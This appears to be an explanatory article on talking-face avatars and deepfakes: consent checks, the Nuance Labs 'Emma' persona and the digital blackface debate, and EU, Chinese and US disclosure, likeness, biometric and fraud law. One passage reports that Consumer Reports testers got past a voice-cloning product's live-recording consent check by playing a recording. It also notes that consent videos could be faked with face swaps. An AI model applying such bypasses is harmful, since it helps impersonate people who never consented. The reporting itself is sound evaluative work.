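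Avatar companies usually require consent from the person pictured. Tavus' *Acceptable Use Policy* requires "explicit, informed consent" before a customer creates a replica of someone. It also requires customers to tell people who talk to the avatar, clearly and prominently, that it is AI. Microsoft has a similar consent rule for custom photo avatars.

In both cases the company makes the customer responsible for obtaining consent. This rule leads honest customers to ask permission and gives the company a reason to close an account if it discovers a breach. But customers can lie about having asked, so companies also need a way to verify consent.

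Developers commonly require the person shown in an avatar to read a consent statement on camera, so that software or staff can compare the face and voice with the material the customer has uploaded. This is easy to add when the avatar is made from video, because the person normally has to cooperate with the filming anyway. Microsoft's custom video avatars, for example, need at least ten minutes of footage of the actor. A photo avatar can be made without that cooperation, since anyone can copy a headshot from a company website, and the person in it may never find out.

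A service could ask for a consent video before it animates a photograph, but customers would lose some of the convenience that makes one-photo avatars attractive. A criminal could also fake the consent video with a face swap or an open talking-face program, the same attack that banks' identity checks face.

In 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested the consent checks of six voice-cloning products, which can supply the voice for a talking-face fake. The testers tried to clone a voice from publicly available recordings, and four of the six products had no technical means of making sure that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording for a user's first clone, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement, which made misuse harder. The test shows that a consent rule in a company's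 terms is poor evidence of a working check, but its results can't be applied directly to avatar companies, whose checks may be better or worse.

Some safeguards also protect famous people better than others. Software can compare an upload with pictures of well-known actors and politicians, but it has no similar collection of pictures of everyone's classmates and former partners. Biometric Update reports that YouTube is extending a tool that finds videos using a person's likeness, so that the person can ask for the videos to be removed. YouTube is offering the tool to creators in its Partner Programme, so most people who might be targeted with a humiliating fake can't use it.

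### Licensed faces and Emma's limits

Nuance Labs avoids much of the consent problem by supplying its avatar's face. Courtney Goffney licensed her likeness for the avatar, Emma, and users of the website can talk to Emma but can't upload a picture of somebody else. The company says it considered more than 200 performers and that the actress it selected chose the name Emma (Jalloh, 2026, *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*). It had money for this kind of work, and *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression* (Schlosser, 2026) reported the new funding two months before the launch.

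Nuance Labs describes Emma and the test version of its API as "intentionally limited (even annoyingly so)". Its personas never claim to be human, and they reject developers' instructions to do so or to pose as a real company or person. Taken literally, this would stop a developer from using Emma to impersonate a bank, but also from making Emma the voice of that bank's own support line. According to Reed's *Emma Ai* (2026), the company also says it won't clone anyone without clear permission.

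According to Skinner, the service is also limited to adults in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada, and works only in English. It is not available in Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Texas or Quebec. Users do not need an account, which makes the service easy to try but gives the company less information for checking ages or recognizing people it has banned.

A licence to use someone's face protects third parties better than it protects the person who signs it. In early 2023, videos circulated in which Synthesia's stock presenters, whose faces belonged to real models, urged support for Burkina Faso's military government. The Guardian later interviewed some models whose likenesses had appeared in propaganda without their knowledge. The models had agreed to let customers use their faces, but they could not approve each script. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* now forbids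 customers to bypass Synthesia's monitoring, so the company has a way to enforce its rules on scripts.

Jalloh raises the same worry about Emma. The licence records what Goffney agreed to at the time, but in two years Emma may be used to sell something different, or Nuance Labs may have a new owner. Jalloh also expects such personas to spread from a website that people choose to visit into customer service, teaching apps and advertisements, where some people won't realise they are talking to AI. The company's disclosure rule addresses that risk only as long as it applies to every developer who uses the system.

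Goffney got some control over what Emma says. Courquet-Lesaulnier reports that the actress said in a TikTok question-and-answer video that she had asked for restrictions on politics, race and religion because she wanted Emma to have an identity separate from her own. She also told Skinner, "I am still my own entity."

### Is Emma digital blackface?

"Digital blackface" usually means non-Black people using Black people's images, voices or mannerisms online to express themselves or entertain others. The term alludes to stage performers who darkened their skin to caricature Black people. Hill reported a week after the launch that critics had applied the term to Emma.

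Courquet-Lesaulnier objects partly to what users do with the avatar. She connects Emma with the "Mammy" stereotype of a Black woman who exists to soothe other people, and argues that the avatar gives users a Black woman they can say anything to. She quotes the critic Rebecca Carroll, who called the wish for a simulated exchange with a Black woman "weird and gross" and told people to leave Black women out of it.

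Jalloh accepts that Goffney consented and that the company paid her, but asks who decided that the face should be Black and who advised on the portrayal. Reed similarly argues that a licence permits the use of one woman's likeness but doesn't settle who has a say in how an AI product portrays a Black woman.

Goffney's part in the work is the best answer to the charge. She is Black, she auditioned, she contributed her own expressions, and she has spoken warmly about the result. She also likes that Emma pushes back when users are rude, which fits poorly with the stereotype of a woman who only soothes. But one performer can't speak for everyone who feels that the avatar represents them. Goffney also asked that Emma avoid race, so Emma, awkwardly, looks and sounds like a Black woman but won't discuss being one. A critic could reasonably object that this uses a Black woman's appearance while leaving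 out her experience, and Goffney could reasonably reply that a machine has no such experience to discuss.

Nuance Labs could settle part of the dispute by explaining how it chose the face and whom it consulted. Jalloh wrote on 16 November that the company had not done so, and on 1 December Reed still described the criticism as unanswered. The company has said that it develops each persona with the person who contributes the likeness. This explains Goffney's role but not the choice Jalloh asks about.

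## What does the law require?

An avatar company's consent rule applies only to its customers, but the law can also apply to people who never signed a contract. Disclosure rules protect viewers, likeness rights protect the person shown, and criminal law deals mainly with sexual images and fraud.

### Telling viewers that a face is generated

The EU's main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Three of the duties in it affect talking faces:

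- A company that supplies an AI system which talks to people must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious.
- A company that supplies a video or voice generator must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made.
- Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must label it so that people can see or hear the label without special tools.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The other two duties still took effect in August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

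The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Under the guidelines, a realistic depiction of a person who never existed counts as a deepfake, so a stock presenter in an advertisement may need a label. A lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff is another example. A notice buried in the terms of use does not count as disclosure.

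Article 50 has no general exemption for open-source developers, but the guidelines exclude components that are not complete AI systems. A developer who publishes a finished app must therefore mark its output, while one who publishes only model weights may not have to.

China has required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Separate rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that they cover services offering continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Providers must tell users that they are not talking to a person, and remind them with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of dependence. The rules do not cover ordinary customer-service bots.

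A third Chinese measure would cover "digital humans", virtual figures that imitate human appearance. The cyberspace regulator published a draft in April and took comments until 6 May (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). In August, the law professor 陈 was still urging the government to bring it into force (2026, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*), and the regulator does not appear to have published a final version.

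The United States has no general federal disclosure rule for avatars, but some states have narrower ones:

| State | Who must disclose | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Businesses whose chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | September 2025 |
| California | Operators of companion chatbots that a reasonable person could take for a human | January 2026 |
| New York | Advertisers who knowingly use a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but no identifiable one | June 2026 |

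A hotel's support avatar would fall under Maine's law and the EU's, but not under California's companion law or China's rules on emotional interaction.

The Commission argues that disclosure lets people adjust how much they trust a system. That may be optimistic, since people apply social habits to machines even when they know they are dealing with a machine. A label can correct a false belief about who is speaking, but it may do less to reduce the influence of a friendly face.

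### Rights over one's own face

A company that correctly labels a video of a stranger may still have no right to use the stranger's face, because a label does not replace the stranger's consent.

On 7 September 2026, China's top court issued guidelines that bar people from making or distributing recognisable digital replicas of others without consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce infringing content can be liable for the harm. The company behind the system can be liable if someone notifies it of the infringement and it fails to act in time. Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) describes these as the court's first judicial rules on AI disputes, based on existing laws because China has no dedicated AI law.

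The draft on digital humans would apply earlier, when someone builds the avatar, and would forbid modelling a particular person without consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* adds that companies would need separate consent to use sensitive personal data for modelling, and would have to delete personal data if the person withdrew consent. The actress behind an avatar like Emma would gain a lot from the deletion rule, although it is unclear whether it would force a company to retire a finished avatar.

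In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to copyright law. People could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face or voice shared without their consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. The government planned for the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal drew attention because it would cover everyone, not only performers whose likeness has a market value.

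In the United States, likeness rights come mainly from state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, is among the broadest. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can be sued. So can anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce unauthorised likenesses. The rule on tools probably would not cover a general avatar service, because such a service has many lawful uses.

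The NO FAKES bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas and require websites to remove unauthorised ones after a complaint. It includes exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. Until Congress passes it, an American's protection depends heavily on which state they live in.

### Biometric privacy

To animate a photograph, software measures the face in it, and some laws restrict that measurement even if nobody ever publishes a video.

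The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a "scan of face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 over a careless violation or $5,000 over a deliberate or reckless one. The law excludes photographs, but several courts have allowed lawsuits over face measurements taken from them. It is unsettled whether the motion code or identity code used to make a one-photo avatar counts as such a scan. An identity code from a face-recognition network, as in MegaAvatar, seems closer to a face scan than a list of mouth movements does.

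Texas also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can sue. Emma is unavailable in both Illinois and Texas, and biometric law is a plausible reason.

EU data protection law treats a face as specially protected biometric data when software processes it to identify someone. An ordinary photograph of a living, identifiable person is still personal data, so a company that uploads one to make a deepfake needs a lawful ground for doing so. If the photograph shows someone other than the user, the user's agreement to the company's terms does not count as that person's consent.

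### Sexual images, removal and fraud

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules.

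The Act covers only intimate images, so the 48-hour duty would not apply to a fake video of a teacher confessing to theft, even though such a video could ruin the teacher's life.

The EU's Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (iMagazine, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami*, 2026). A company breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one without adequate safeguards when such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result. Violations carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

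Two details limit the ban. Altering a picture does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Software that only makes the mouth move in an existing nude photograph might therefore fall outside the ban, although the distinction would matter little to the victim. The ban on *using* such systems applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A spiteful former partner may therefore have to be prosecuted under national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of manipulated sexual images that are likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

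Existing fraud law covers scams that use AI-generated faces, because obtaining money by deception is fraud whether the criminal uses AI, make-up or a forged letter. In the United States, federal wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and an FTC rule in force since April 2024 also forbids posing as a business or government agency.

### One photograph, three uses

Suppose someone copies a colleague's picture from the company website, uploads it to an avatar service and makes the colleague speak. The user then posts the video from a personal social media account. The table compares the user's position in the EU and in Tennessee:

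| Use of the video | EU AI Act | Other law in the EU | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled satire | No breach | Possible breach of image and data protection rights | Probably lawful |
| Unlabelled joke | No breach if purely personal | Probable breach of image rights, possible defamation | Possible civil liability |
| Obtaining money | Missing label is a breach if the user does this regularly for gain | Fraud | Fraud, and civil liability |

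The duty to label deepfakes falls on professional users. The European Commission excludes people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media, so someone who posts one as a joke would not have to label it under this duty. The Commission's May draft seems to have been stricter, since Conventus Law described its personal exemption as "narrower than it reads". The exemption would not apply if the user regularly earned money from the account. If an employer had ordered the video for a staff party, the employer would be responsible for the label.

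The colleague still has rights under other laws. In 2003 the EU's top court ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who put personal details about her fellow volunteers on a website. The exemption for household activities did not cover her website, because anyone on the internet could read it. The same reasoning should apply to a public video of a colleague, so the user would need a lawful ground for using the photograph. Many countries also give people rights over their own image. Germany has generally required consent to distribute a person's portrait since 1907.

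Labelling something as satire does not give anyone permission to use a person's face. Under the Commission's guidelines, deployers must still respect personality rights. The Commission defines satire as humorous criticism of "society, politics, business or public figures", and a colleague is unlikely to be a public figure. This definition only determines whether a professional user may choose a more discreet label.

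In Tennessee, the ELVIS Act protects satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment does. The exception doesn't require a label, so an unlabelled joke could also qualify. But a realistic video that viewers think is real is harder to defend as parody. The colleague could also sue for defamation or for being shown in a "false light", a claim Tennessee courts recognise. For a private person, the likely damages may be less than the legal fees.

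When the user sends the video to the payroll department and asks for a transfer, the labelling rules hardly matter, because the user has committed fraud in both places. In Tennessee, the colleague may also have a claim if the video reached the public.

The avatar service has its own duties in all three cases. In the EU it must mark the file, even if the user is exempt from labelling it. It does not become a party to the fraud merely because a customer lied about consent, but ignoring a complaint weakens its legal position under national law. The social media platform is not a deployer under the AI Act, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires the very largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists marking deepfakes prominently as one way to do so.

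### Enforcement so far

The EU's rules are too new to have a track record. As of 5 December, older generators have had to mark their output for only three days. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office alone oversees companies that build both the general-purpose model and the product on top of it, such as Google with Gemini. The Omnibus allows the office to inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

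China has moved sooner. In April 2024, in the country's first case of its kind, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that an AI copy of a person's identifiable voice could infringe their rights. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, partly because of the labelling rules. In November, 中新网's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) reported a crackdown on accounts that use AI to impersonate public figures. Much of this information comes from state media, which have little reason to report cases in which the authorities failed to act.

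In the United States, the largest payments have come from lawsuits under biometric privacy laws. Facebook settled an Illinois class action over face tagging for $650 million, and its parent company, Meta, agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Neither case involved generated faces, but both give avatar companies a reason to be careful with uploaded photos.

Impersonation cases have been less successful. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

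### Free speech, parody and borders

Critics of deepfake laws worry that rules aimed at deception will also restrict jokes. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a mock campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued over two California laws on election deepfakes. One would have required parodies to carry a label in type as large as any other on the screen, and on his video the label would have filled the frame. A federal judge struck down that law on free-speech grounds in August 2025. He also struck down the other, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because federal law generally shields websites from liability for what users post.

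Supporters of regulation can reply that the rules were defeated because they were too broad, and that narrower ones stand a better chance. The EU asks professional users to disclose deepfakes in evident satire, but only in a way that does not spoil the work. That is a sensible compromise, but comedians still have to guess whether an official will find their satire evident.

The Take It Down Act gives a website 48 hours to judge a complaint. The website risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps an image up, but none under the Act if it wrongly removes one. Digital rights groups expect websites to delete lawful pictures to be safe, and people could file false complaints to silence others. Defenders of the Act answer that an intimate image can spread across a school in an afternoon. A complaint must also carry a signature and a statement made in good faith. The short deadline seems justified for intimate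 images, because a website can put back a wrongly removed picture but cannot restore a victim's privacy. The case for the same deadline is much weaker for likenesses in general, because it would put much more political speech and comedy at risk, an objection that the NO FAKES bill faces.

A third dispute concerns companies outside the EU. The AI Act applies to them if people in the EU use their systems' output, and the Commission treats anyone who posts a deepfake on the open internet as foreseeing that Europeans will see it. A small foreign studio could reasonably complain that it cannot study every country's law before publishing a video. The guidelines partly address this by excluding foreign companies whose content reaches Europe through channels they could not foresee or control, but that exclusion does little for a studio that posts its videos publicly.

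The law is also hardest to enforce against the people who do the most harm. A fine based on turnover does not deter an anonymous gang, and investigators may have to trace the gang through several countries. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong cooperated quickly to withhold money for one victim, which helped him more than any labelling rule could have.
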